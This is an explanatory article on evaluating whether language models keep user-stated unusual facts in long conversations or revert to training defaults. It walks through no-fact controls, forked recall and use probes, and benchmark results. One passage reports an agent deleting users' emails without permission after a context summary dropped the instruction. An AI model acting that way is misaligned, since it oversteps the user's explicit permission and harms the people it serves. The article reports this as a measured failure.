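# Measuring whether user-stated facts survive long conversations against a language model's defaults

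## What it means for a stated fact to survive a conversation

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers using both what the user has said in the conversation and general patterns it learned in training. The two usually agree, but they conflict when a user's circumstances are unusual. The assistant may then get the details right for a while and later write as though the usual case applied. Measuring this failure takes care because several other faults produce the same incorrect text.

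The example throughout is an invented conversation. In the first message, a user says that their son Micheal, spelled that way, has two fathers and cannot eat rice. The user then asks for help with a birthday invitation, a packing list, a note to a teacher, and a week of dinners. By the twentieth message, although the user has not taken back any of the three facts, the assistant writes "Michael", or suggests that "his mum" sign the school form, or puts risotto on Thursday's menu.

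### How a model reads a conversation

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likely ones. These probabilities come largely from pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Continuations that are frequent in that text get high probabilities. "Michael" is far more frequent than "Micheal", and many instances of "Micheal" are presumably typing errors.

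Language models favor frequent text even in tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, tested models on rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places. The rule is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. The paper's hypothesis also predicts that when the model makes a mistake, it will "regularize", producing a more probable sentence that resembles the right one. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better but had the same weakness. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

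Those models are old, but newer ones still make this type of mistake. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested models on modernising the spelling of English texts from 1500 to 1650, with an explicit rule to leave proper names alone. The best run, by GLM-5.2, got almost 98% of the words right but still changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter". This is similar to what happens to Micheal, except that the rule was in the same prompt as the name, with no conversation in between.

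The model receives what the user types through its context window, the text it can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each new request carries the whole earlier conversation along with the new message, and that the company's current models have room for up to a million tokens. Twenty turns, each consisting of a user message and the reply, use little of that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, joined real chat logs end to end and got about 101,000 tokens for 257 user messages, or roughly 8,000 tokens for twenty turns. The logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and replies may have grown longer since, but even if turns were ten times as long, the sentence about Micheal would still be in the window at turn 20.

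A stated fact can still be in the context window and have little effect on the model's response. For each new token, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token in the window a weight and draws information from each in proportion to its weight, so a fact whose tokens receive low weights contributes little. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

Researchers call what a model has stored in its weights parametric knowledge, as distinct from what it reads in the conversation. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) looked at questions on which the two conflict and found that models relied on parametric knowledge more often as the context grew longer. Its questions were not about users' own lives, but the result gives some reason to expect models to fall back on their defaults late in a conversation.

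### Defaults, atypical facts and reversion

A model's default is what it says or assumes when nobody has told it otherwise. The default is usually the most frequent case in the training data, though it can differ between models. Asking the same question without the user's fact (a no-fact control) reveals it. *BrainBench* (2026) shows how strong a default can be. Walking is normally the sensible choice when a destination is nearby, and models tend to recommend it even when the errand requires the car, such as a trip to a car wash. Although the models have the relevant knowledge about car washes, their average accuracy on puzzles of this type was 40%.

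An atypical fact is a true statement by the user about their own situation that differs from the model's default. Reversion is an error in which the model answers with its default even though the user has told it an atypical fact.

The three facts about Micheal are not equally easy to test. His name has one obvious default spelling, "Michael", but risotto is one of hundreds of possible dinners. A pasta suggestion doesn't show that the assistant used the fact about risotto, since it might have suggested pasta anyway.

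*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model replacing a fact it was given. In the study, nine models had to turn small sets of structured data into sentences, using only the data and keeping every value exact. Some sets were true and others contained deliberately false entries. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical year.

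Such slips were rare, however. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, the false sets scored only 0.049 points below the true ones, and for the largest models the averages were 4.92 and 4.94. This is evidence against the expectation that models routinely overwrite unusual information. But the test covered a single turn, with the data in the prompt, so it doesn't show what happens nineteen turns later. The false data also differ from the facts users state about their own lives. A wrong date for a famous battle looks like a mistake, whereas a parent is the best available authority on the spelling of a child's name.

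### Who bears the cost

Most users will never notice reversion, because the default describes them. If an assistant loses track of a boy called Michael who lives with his mother and father and eats everything, it assumes the usual case and is right. The same lapse causes an error only for a family like Micheal's. Accuracy averaged over all users can therefore be high even when nearly all the failures affect a few of them.

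The consequences of losing a stated fact vary. If a name is misspelled on a form, somebody has to correct it or apply again. If the boy reads a cheerful reference to his mum in a letter, he will see that the writer had some other family in mind. If he eats rice, he may become ill.

Taken together, uncommon circumstances are also less rare than the phrase suggests. The British campaign I Am Not a Typo ran children's names through Microsoft Word's UK English dictionary, which flagged 5,492 of 13,532 names given in England and Wales, or 41%, according to Cambrian News. For babies born in Northern Ireland in 2022, the figure was 42%, and the rejected names were often Irish, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024). These figures count names, not children, and Microsoft has since added Welsh names to its spell-checker. A language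 model may well handle many of the same names correctly. Still, the figures give some idea of how many people a tool inconveniences when it treats the common spelling as the correct one.

### Errors that look like reversion

Suppose that the assistant has just written "Michael". The word alone does not reveal the cause.

The sentence from turn 1 may be gone. Some chat applications drop the oldest text once the window is full, and many systems compact a long conversation by replacing it with a summary. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In their larger tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

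A model that has forgotten the spelling "Micheal" will also write "Michael", because it has only its default to use. The output is the same as in reversion, but fixing it requires somebody to restate the fact. Even that may not be enough. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

Chance is another possible cause. Models pick tokens partly at random, so the same conversation can turn out differently on a second run. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models identical tasks either in one message or spread over several turns. Spreading them out lowered performance by 39% on average, mostly because the models became less consistent. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on a 100-point scale. A single "Michael" in one run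 is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause. If the errors were random, though, some should read "Micheel", and "Michael" should change to "Micheal" about as often as the reverse.

Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers, so a chance slip can also persist. Once the model has written "Michael", the input at every later turn includes that spelling alongside the user's.

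A user can pressure an assistant into disregarding a stated fact, for example by remarking that a little rice surely can't hurt. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) points to research in which persuasion over several turns changed the positions that models took. The pressure need not concern the fact itself. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) had seven models develop research proposals under fixed constraints for six turns. Adherence to the constraints, scored from 0 to 4, was about a third of a point lower when the user kept asking for more novelty or an extra component than when the user only wrote "Continue". An evaluation of reversion therefore needs filler turns that give the model no reason to abandon the fact, or it will measure eagerness to please.

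Models also make up details that nobody supplied. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about a person and asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims about the person went beyond the evidence. If the assistant writes that Micheal loves football, it has invented a detail, quite possibly by drawing on the same typical cases, but it has not contradicted anything. The two errors may affect different people, since the rate of invention was 37.0% for people who defied stereotypes and 44.8% for people who fitted them.

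Whether a response counts as invention or reversion depends on the wording of the fact. A boy with two fathers might also have a mother, so a strict test would count "his mum" as a reversion only if the user had said that his fathers were his only parents.

Finally, an answer that contradicts an earlier fact may be right, because the fact may have changed. If the user reports at turn 12 that an allergist has cleared Micheal to eat rice, risotto at turn 20 is a good suggestion. Wang and colleagues treat a user's constraint as binding until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, and the same rule suits personal facts. Models can also break this rule by following constraints that the user has revoked. In *StateWise* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 11% of the turns after the change. If the facts in an evaluation never change, its results cannot distinguish a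 model that follows the user's updates from one that repeats the first thing it read.

### What an evaluation has to show

A finding of reversion needs evidence on three points, and few existing studies supply all of them.

A wrong answer counts as a return to the model's default only if it matches what the model would have said without the stated fact. The evaluator must therefore establish that default beforehand. If the default is "Michael", for example, the wrong answer "Mitchell" does not count.

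The fact also has to be available to the model when it makes the error, which at a minimum means the sentence is still in the context window. Stronger evidence comes from asking the model to repeat the fact (a recall probe) and separately making an ordinary request that depends on it (a use probe). Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested standing instructions this way on seven models. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the instruction it had just broken, or 84.4% when they left out one especially unreliable model. This rules out plain forgetting for most of the failures. They still may not be reversions to the model's defaults, because many of the instructions were rules such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and the study counted any violation, whether or not it moved toward a default.

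Lastly, the errors have to become more frequent as the conversation goes on. If they do not, the model has trouble with unusual information in general, and a single message would expose the problem just as well. The evidence for this increase is mixed. *StateWise* reports that persistence, the share of still-valid constraints that a response respects, fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Zhu and Yuan found almost no decline, with 90.9% success at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, though they tested mostly much larger models and used a stricter score that also required a good answer to the current request. Since longer conversations do not always produce more errors, an evaluator has to plot the errors turn by turn (a drift curve) before attributing them to the conversation.

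Such a curve should include only trials in which the model used the stated fact at the start. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) told two commercial models to store all amounts of money in a program as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, then made an unrelated request, and finally asked for the full program again. It counted only trials in which the model had followed the rule at the outset. Similarly, if an assistant writes "Michael" instead of "Micheal" in its first reply, it never adopted the stated spelling, so the next nineteen turns cannot have caused the error.

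## Finding out what the model would say without the fact

A model can pass a test of personal facts without using any of them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models, programs that score a chatbot's responses, prefer the response that suits a particular user. Without any information about the user, the reward models succeeded 70–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because individual wishes overlap with common ones, such as a wish for clear structure. A score of 75% with the user's profile supplied would therefore not show that the profile had contributed anything.

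### The no-fact control

For the note to Micheal's teacher, the evaluator runs the no-fact control by deleting the sentence about his two fathers, leaving everything else in place, and asking for the note again. If the assistant then mentions "his mum" in 18 of 20 runs and "his dad" in the other two, its default is "his mum". The note is a prior-conflict item in that case, because the fact makes the default wrong. If the assistant mostly wrote "his dad", the item would be prior-correct. Micheal's name needs a different control, because deleting it leaves the assistant nothing to spell. The evaluator could instead describe how the name sounds and ask the assistant to write it.

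A single run is not enough to establish a default. Suppose the model has no preference on an item and picks each of two answers half the time. An evaluator relying on one run would label the item a conflict half the time by chance. In the real test, the model would then have an even chance of answering correctly even if it ignored the fact, so a test made up of such items would show an override rate of about 0.5. With repeated runs, the evaluator can require the same answer in, for example, 18 out of 20 runs and set aside items with no stable default.

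The wording of the question also affects the answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as a wrong capital for a country, and checked whether the models answered with the statement or with what they had memorised. Rephrasing the question changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, so the control should use exactly the same wording as the real test. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counted something as a model's belief only if the model gave the same answer to every paraphrase and rejected the alternative. This excludes some real defaults, but those that remain are fairly reliable. Models sometimes decline to answer, and *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) discarded questions to which a model replied "Unknown".

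Well-chosen questions produce more conflicts between the user's stated fact and the model's default. The guidelines in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) require questions that give no hint of the user's preference and that a model would probably get wrong if it answered naturally without knowing that preference. The question writer is still guessing what the default is, so the guess needs to be checked against each model.

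### Conflicts differ from model to model

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) first asked models factual questions without supporting text. They kept only the questions where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document they would show it next. This left 33% of 7,785 trivia questions for Llama2-7B, 27% for Mistral-7B and 15% for Mixtral-8x7B.

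Override rates computed on such different sets are hard to compare. The model with the most knowledge was left with the fewest questions, and these were probably the more obscure ones, so it could score worse just because its test was harder. To correct for this, an evaluator can also score every model on one common set of conflict items.

A low rate of reversion may also mean that a model had no default to return to. Some of the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never gave a book's real author once the prompt had named a false one. But when the researchers left out the false statement, many of these models could not name a single author correctly, so their low rate of reversion does not show that they attended carefully to the prompt.

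### A test built on conflicts: MWE-ECL

*MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete example of this method. It uses familiar phrases that have both a figurative and a literal sense. Each prompt opens with a short scene, called the anchor, and ends with a sentence such as "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." In one version, the scene is a warehouse full of dried beans, so Riley has spilled actual beans. In the other, a team is guarding the plans for a product launch, so Riley has revealed a secret. Neutral filler separates the scene from the sentence, at seven lengths from zero to about 128,000 tokens.

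The researchers gave each model three prompts. In the interpretation prompt, the model must choose which of two readings is right. In the retrieval prompt, it must identify the opening scene. The no-anchor prompt is the no-fact control. It repeats the interpretation question but replaces the scene with a note that does not settle which reading is right.

Combining 25 phrases, two senses and seven lengths gave 350 items per model. Without the scene, the models mostly chose the figurative reading, which was wrong for half of the items, so each model had between 170 and 180 prior-conflict items.

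For each item, let *y* be the right answer, *p* the model's answer without the scene and *a* its answer with the scene. Let *C* be the set of prior-conflict items, those where *p* ≠ *y*. The three measures are:

- Override rate = (items in *C* with *a* = *y*) ÷ (all items in *C*)
- Retrieval-conditioned override = (items in *C* with *a* = *y* and the scene correctly identified) ÷ (items in *C* with the scene correctly identified)
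- Preservation = (items outside *C* with *a* = *y*) ÷ (all items outside *C*)

The second measure leaves out items on which the model could not identify the scene when asked. He and colleagues obtained these results, with retrieval measured on the conflict items only:

| Model | Conflict items | Retrieval | Override | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 175 | 0.989 | 0.806 | 0.977 |
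| Qwen3.6-35B | 177 | 0.994 | 0.870 | 0.994 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 180 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 178 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 170 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.000 |
| GLM-4.7 | 171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GLM-5.1 | 174 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 174 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retrieval-conditioned override ranged from 0.809 to 1.000, almost the same as plain override, so failure to find the scene explains very little. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap between retrieval and override, at 0.183 (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.295), and the only one that remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

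The retrieval and interpretation questions were sent in separate requests, so the model might have found the scene in one and missed it in the other. The researchers therefore put both questions to three of the models in a single prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the scene every time but still chose the wrong reading in four or five of every 50 cases. MiniMax-M3 had a smaller gap between identifying the scene and reading it correctly, and GLM-5.1 made no mistakes. The next section discusses the difference between recalling a fact and using it, including ways to question the model on a copy of the conversation.

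Each model's conflict set had an average overlap of between 0.73 and 0.83 with the other models' sets, measured as shared items divided by items in either set. On a common set of 182 hard items, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.813, and the models ranked in the same order as in the table.

With no filler, DeepSeek V4 Pro corrected every conflict. Its override rate fell to 0.846 with 512 tokens of filler and stayed between 0.68 and 0.80 from about 2,000 tokens onward. Most of the drop therefore came at a length that a conversation can reach within several turns. However, the order of the answer options also varied between lengths, so the differences may not be due to length alone.

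The filler also changed some of the defaults, with between 4% and 18% of the no-anchor answers, depending on the model, switching sense when the filler grew from nothing to 128,000 tokens. When the researchers added 16 sentences that favoured the wrong reading, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy without the scene dropped by 38 points, while its retrieval hardly changed. A default measured in an empty chat may therefore differ from the default at turn 20, so a no-fact control should keep everything in the conversation except the fact. The control should also be repeated, even when the software always picks the most likely token, because in three such passes with 64,000 tokens of filler, Qwen3.6-35B gave the same no-anchor answer every time on only 92% of the items.

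It is uncertain how far these results apply to personal facts. The items are idioms, chosen because their figurative senses are strong defaults, and the models picked between two given readings instead of writing freely. The filler was administrative text and contained no user requests. The scene also implies the answer without stating it, so some errors may be failures of inference, whereas "Micheal, spelled that way" needs no inference. The researchers turned extended reasoning off for five models and left the other three at their providers' default reasoning settings. Those three were the only models with perfect scores, and the difference in settings may account for part of the gap.

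### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a test has 200 items about users' circumstances. The no-fact control shows that the model's default conflicts with the user's fact on 150 items and is right on the other 50. Once the users have stated their facts, the model correctly answers 120 of the 150 conflict items, an override rate of 0.80, and 49 of the other 50, a preservation rate of 0.98. Overall accuracy is 169 out of 200, or 84.5%, which doesn't show that 30 of the 31 errors affected users whose circumstances differed from the model's default.

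Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. If only 50 of the 200 items were conflicts, the same model would score 93.5%. A model that ignored every stated fact would score 75% with 50 conflicts and 25% with 150, although its override rate would be zero in both cases. He and colleagues found similarly that all eight of their models met a pass mark of 80% accuracy at the longest filler, including the one that left about a fifth of its conflicts uncorrected.

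Preservation guards against a model getting a high override rate by applying the unusual fact everywhere, for instance by writing "Micheal Jackson" when the user asks for a party playlist. On a smaller set of Chinese phrases, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 70 right answers without the scene but got 8 of them wrong with it. *FutureBench* (2026) documents a related fault with false information. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary when it had no passage to read, but under one prompt it gave the false name that the researchers had planted in a passage.

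### Typical twins

The no-fact control does not show whether the model can do the task when the user's circumstances are ordinary. To test this, an evaluator can write a typical twin, a copy of the conversation in which the boy is called Michael, lives with his mother and father, and can eat anything. If the assistant leaves the boy's name off the invitation in both versions, the unusual spelling did not cause the omission.

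Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and found that models often failed them. For 64 of the edited puzzles, they wrote a twin with the same logic in a new setting. In one, chameleons changing colour became football fans switching teams. All nine models did better on the twins. OpenAI's o3 went from 75% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. Since the logic was the same, the resemblance to a famous puzzle probably lowered their scores on the edited versions.

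Even so, the difference in scores between twins can exaggerate the harm. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), memorisation made models more likely to answer a genuine riddle correctly and less likely to answer an altered version correctly, so the gap between the two versions includes both the help and the harm. The same is true of Michael and Micheal, since an assistant that has lost track of the name still gets "Michael" right.

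A third version of the conversation, with a fact for which the model has no strong default, can separate the two effects. Wang (2026) did this with invented definitions in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest", and "hospital" was a wrong answer suggested by the word's usual meaning. A neutral prompt gave the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". On average, each of the 11 models favoured the right answer less strongly when the defined word had strong associations. In the neutral version of the birthday conversation, the child could be called Steven, because "Stephen" and "Steven" are both common and the model's defaults give it little help with either spelling.

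*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared ordinary and unusual versions of tasks and found that models that did well on the ordinary version generally also did well on the unusual one. A model's score on the unusual version therefore partly reflects its general ability, which is another reason to report both scores.

### Counting the errors that match the default

A model may do worse on the atypical version without reverting to its default. The evaluator can check for reversion by calculating the default-directed error share, which is the number of wrong answers that match the default divided by the total number of wrong answers.

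The share of errors that repeat the model's default answer can be very small. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the real names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and asked the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, all nine models did worse with the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors repeated the answer from the real version. Kortukov and colleagues found that after reading a document that corrected it, Llama2-7B kept its original wrong answer 1.6% of the time on average and gave a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time, so about 7% of its errors repeated the default.

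The result was very different with pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on altered images, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, mostly by asking them to count things. The researchers had first confirmed that the models answered correctly about the unaltered images. On the altered ones, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers, or about 91% of the errors, matched the default the researchers had predicted.

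These studies differ in too many ways for a single explanation, but how much the altered material still resembles the original may be important for personal facts. The invented texts in *MemoReason* contained few reminders of the originals, whereas a four-striped Adidas logo still looks like an Adidas logo. Accuracy was lower when Tighidet and colleagues replaced only about half of the details than when they replaced all of them. A conversation about Micheal resembles the half-changed text, because nearly everything in it would also fit an ordinary family.

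In *MWE-ECL* the models had only two options, so every error on a conflict item matched the default, and the share of errors matching the default would be 100% whatever caused them. In free writing, a model can be wrong in many ways, so a match with the default is more informative.

When a model's answer matches the one it would give without the fact, the evaluator still cannot tell where the model went wrong. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem. In one case the model understood the new problem and correctly worked out −1, but at the last step it decided that a number of feet could not be negative and changed its answer to 20, the original solution.

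### How strong is the default?

Some defaults are presumably harder to override than others, so an evaluator may want to group conflict items by the strength of the default, measured for example by the probability the model assigns to its default answer when the fact is absent. Wang compared the probabilities of the tempting word and the right word in a prompt containing no special definition. After adjusting for other differences, each tenfold increase in the model's preference for the tempting word in that prompt went with a further drop of about 23% in the odds of the right word once the definition applied. This relationship held for three of the four kinds of definition, but not for definitions that reversed a word's meaning, such as "small" meaning "big".

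When an answer has several wordings, the probability of any one wording can understate how likely the model is to give that answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea, so each looks less likely than the idea is. "Mum", "mom" and "mother" would do the same. An evaluator should therefore add the probabilities of the variants together.

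Probability spread over unlisted wordings does not always affect which answer comes first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for this. The unlisted wordings cannot change the order of the top two listed answers if their total probability is smaller than the gap between those two answers. For example, if "mother" has a probability of 0.60, "father" 0.25 and everything else 0.15, the gap is 0.35, so "mother" stays ahead however the 0.15 is divided.

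If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them from repeated runs. These estimates are too coarse to separate strong defaults from very strong ones. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.95 has about a 36% chance of appearing in all of 20 runs, and one with a probability of 0.999 has about a 98% chance.

The other approach is to count how often a word or name occurs in ordinary text. This requires no access to the model and sometimes predicts its mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* describes GPT-4 counting 29 letters as 30, a number that occurs much more often in text. But overall frequency does not show how likely a word is in a particular setting, such as "Mum" on a school form.

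Frequency also predicts some models' behaviour better than others'. Fouilhé and colleagues expected models to hold on to memorised facts more firmly when the country in question was often mentioned in text. They found a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models and none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models may have trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts well, or the word counts, which came from public sources, may not resemble the models' actual training data. Either way, counts from public text are a poor substitute for prompting the model directly.

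## Testing recall and use separately

When the assistant writes "his mum" in the note to Micheal's teacher, an evaluator will want to know whether the model still has access to the sentence about two fathers. The evaluator can ask, but the question and its answer then stay in the context window as a fresh reminder, and the next note may be right only because of them.

### Forking the conversation

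A forked probe avoids this problem. The evaluator makes two copies of the conversation up to turn 20 and adds a different message to each. One copy receives the recall probe, such as "Who did I say my son's parents are?" The other receives the use probe, such as "Please write a short note to his teacher about Friday's trip." If the test goes on to turn 21, it continues from the copy with the use probe, so the scored conversation never contains a recall question. Forking needs no special access to the model, because each request already includes the whole conversation.

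Neither message may give away the answer. A request for a note "to Micheal's teacher" supplies the spelling being tested, so the user has to write "my son's teacher" instead.

Each fork has four possible outcomes. The counts in this table are invented, for a test with 100 forks:

| Recall probe | Use probe | Likely explanation | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can find the fact and applies it | 70 |
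| Right | Wrong | The model can find the fact but did not apply it | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | A lucky guess or a faulty recall probe | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model has lost the fact or cannot find it | 6 |

If the model names both fathers in the recall copy but writes "his mum" in the note in the other copy, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The error is a reversion if the no-fact control also produced "his mum". If both replies are wrong, that suggests forgetting. A correct note with a wrong recall answer is harder to interpret. For example, the model may have refused the recall question or written a note vague enough to suit any family.

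In the invented results, the model recalls the fact in 92 forks and uses it in 72, a net gap of 20 points. It recalls the fact without using it in 22 forks and uses it without recalling it in 2, so the two replies disagree in 24. The same totals of 92 and 72 could come from anywhere between 20 and 36 disagreements. An evaluator who tests recall on one set of conversations and use on another sees only the totals.

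Zhu and Yuan therefore compare the replies fork by fork. Let *r* be 1 if the recall answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the same for the use probe. They call the mismatch State Integrity Collapse, or SIC, and split it into two signed parts:

- SIC⁺ = (forks with *r* = 1 and *b* = 0) ÷ (all forks)
- SIC⁻ = (forks with *r* = 0 and *b* = 1) ÷ (all forks)

The sum of the two is the total rate of disagreement (0.24 in the example), and their difference is the net gap (0.20). The table also gives the rate of use among forks with correct recall, which is 70 out of 92, or 76%. This is the same calculation as retrieval-conditioned override if every fork is a prior-conflict item.

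Some disagreement will occur by chance, since the model generates the two replies separately. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at each task, independently, would produce about 9 recall-only and 9 use-only forks in every hundred. An imbalance between these two counts is better evidence of a gap than disagreement alone. If both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would occur about once in 28,000 tests.

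### The task has to depend on the fact

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as using a fact. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who talked to an AI diary companion over four months, and found 72 moments when a user referred back to an earlier conversation or tested the companion's memory. With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the earlier facts, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. In one case, a user planned to relax to the music the companion had recommended. The model wished the user a peaceful moment without naming any music, though it could list Bruno Mars and Ryuichi Sakamoto when asked.

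These were real users' own facts over a long period, which is rare in this literature, but the 71-point gap greatly overstates how often the model was wrong, because a kind reply that leaves out Bruno Mars contains no error. On a looser measure that counted replies showing any memory of the topic, the model succeeded 22.2% of the time. A test of reversion needs requests where ignoring the fact produces a mistake, such as a request to fill in a form that asks for both parents' names.

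Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *We Are What We Remember*, where they scored whether a reply acted on a memory, for instance by keeping the distance that a user had asked for. Their conversations were synthetic, modelled on a month of real users' chats with fictional characters. Even with the relevant memories in the prompt, the model acted on them in only 50.65% of situations, and in 20% of those that depended on a personal preference, though it answered 96.67% of direct questions correctly. A system the researchers built, which first reasons about what the user needs, acted on memories in 59.03% of situations but answered only 82.58% of direct questions correctly, so a system can get better at using memories without getting better at recalling them.

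The direct questions and the situations were separate sets, so these figures show the net gap between recall and use, but not how often the model recalled a fact and failed to use it. Neither study measured the model's defaults.

### StateTrack-Bench

Zhu and Yuan's StateTrack-Bench applies forked probes to constraints that hold for a whole conversation. Each conversation has one constraint, which may be a numerical limit, a format, a role or persona, a fact to remember, or a logical rule such as never recommending a product above $50. One-off requests, such as asking for a Spanish restaurant, do not qualify.

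Distractor turns separate the constraint from the test. They stay on the same general topic, share almost no words with the constraint, and become more demanding as the conversation continues. After the rule about three bullet points, for example, the user might ask for the pros and cons of each approach. This is realistic, but later requests make the model more likely to break the constraint even apart from the added text, so a failure at turn 12 may not be caused by the length of the conversation.

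The researchers gave each of seven models 125 probes, 25 at each of turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. A response passes the main measure, strict joint retention, only if it obeys the constraint and properly answers the current request. For every failure, the researchers then used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the constraint.

| Model | Retention, all turns | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures | Failures with recall intact |
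|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64.0% | 54.0% | 47 | 43 |
| All | 91.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 79 | 70 |

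Average retention hardly changed between turn 3 and turn 12, and three models did better at the end than at the start. This counts against the simple explanation that the user's words influence the model less with each turn until the default takes over. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro declined by much, and with 25 probes per turn, its ten-point drop amounts to two or three responses.

Second, facts were the easiest type of constraint. Retention was 93.7% for facts, 91.4% for both numerical limits and formats, 89.7% for personas and 88.6% for logical rules. (A table in the paper gives 95.4% for facts, but the figures in that table do not average out to the overall score, whereas these do.)

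Micheal's family may still be a harder case, because StateTrack-Bench has no control condition without the facts, so we can't tell whether its facts had to compete with a default. The published prompt also puts the constraint in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and tells the model that the constraint applies to every response. A parent who mentions a spelling once gives a much weaker signal.

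Two extensions to turn 50 gave different results. In a pilot with 40 scenarios and three models, retention at turn 50 was 95.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, lower in each case than at turn 12. The other extension left out Gemini, covered only numerical, format and logical constraints, and scored only whether responses obeyed the constraint. Average obedience was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50, and GPT-5.4 did exactly as well at turn 50 as at turn 12. At turn 50, the models could still restate every numerical constraint but broke 5 of 24. All five breaches involved counting something within the response, and miscounting is not the same as returning to a default.

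### How much of the failure is failure to use?

The 70 failures with recall intact make up the 88.6% that Zhu and Yuan emphasise. The researchers asked for recall only after a failure, so the main test cannot measure how often a model obeyed a constraint it could not state. Strict joint retention also requires a good answer to the current request, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the constraint.

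A smaller audit corrected both problems by running the two probes on all 70 of its outputs and scoring the constraint separately. Thirty outputs failed the strict test, but 17 of those had obeyed the constraint. The models both recalled and used the constraint in 47 forks, only recalled it in 3, only used it in 10, and did neither in 10. They therefore obeyed constraints more often than they could state them, which made the net gap negative. Of the 14 forks about facts, four showed use only and none showed recall only.

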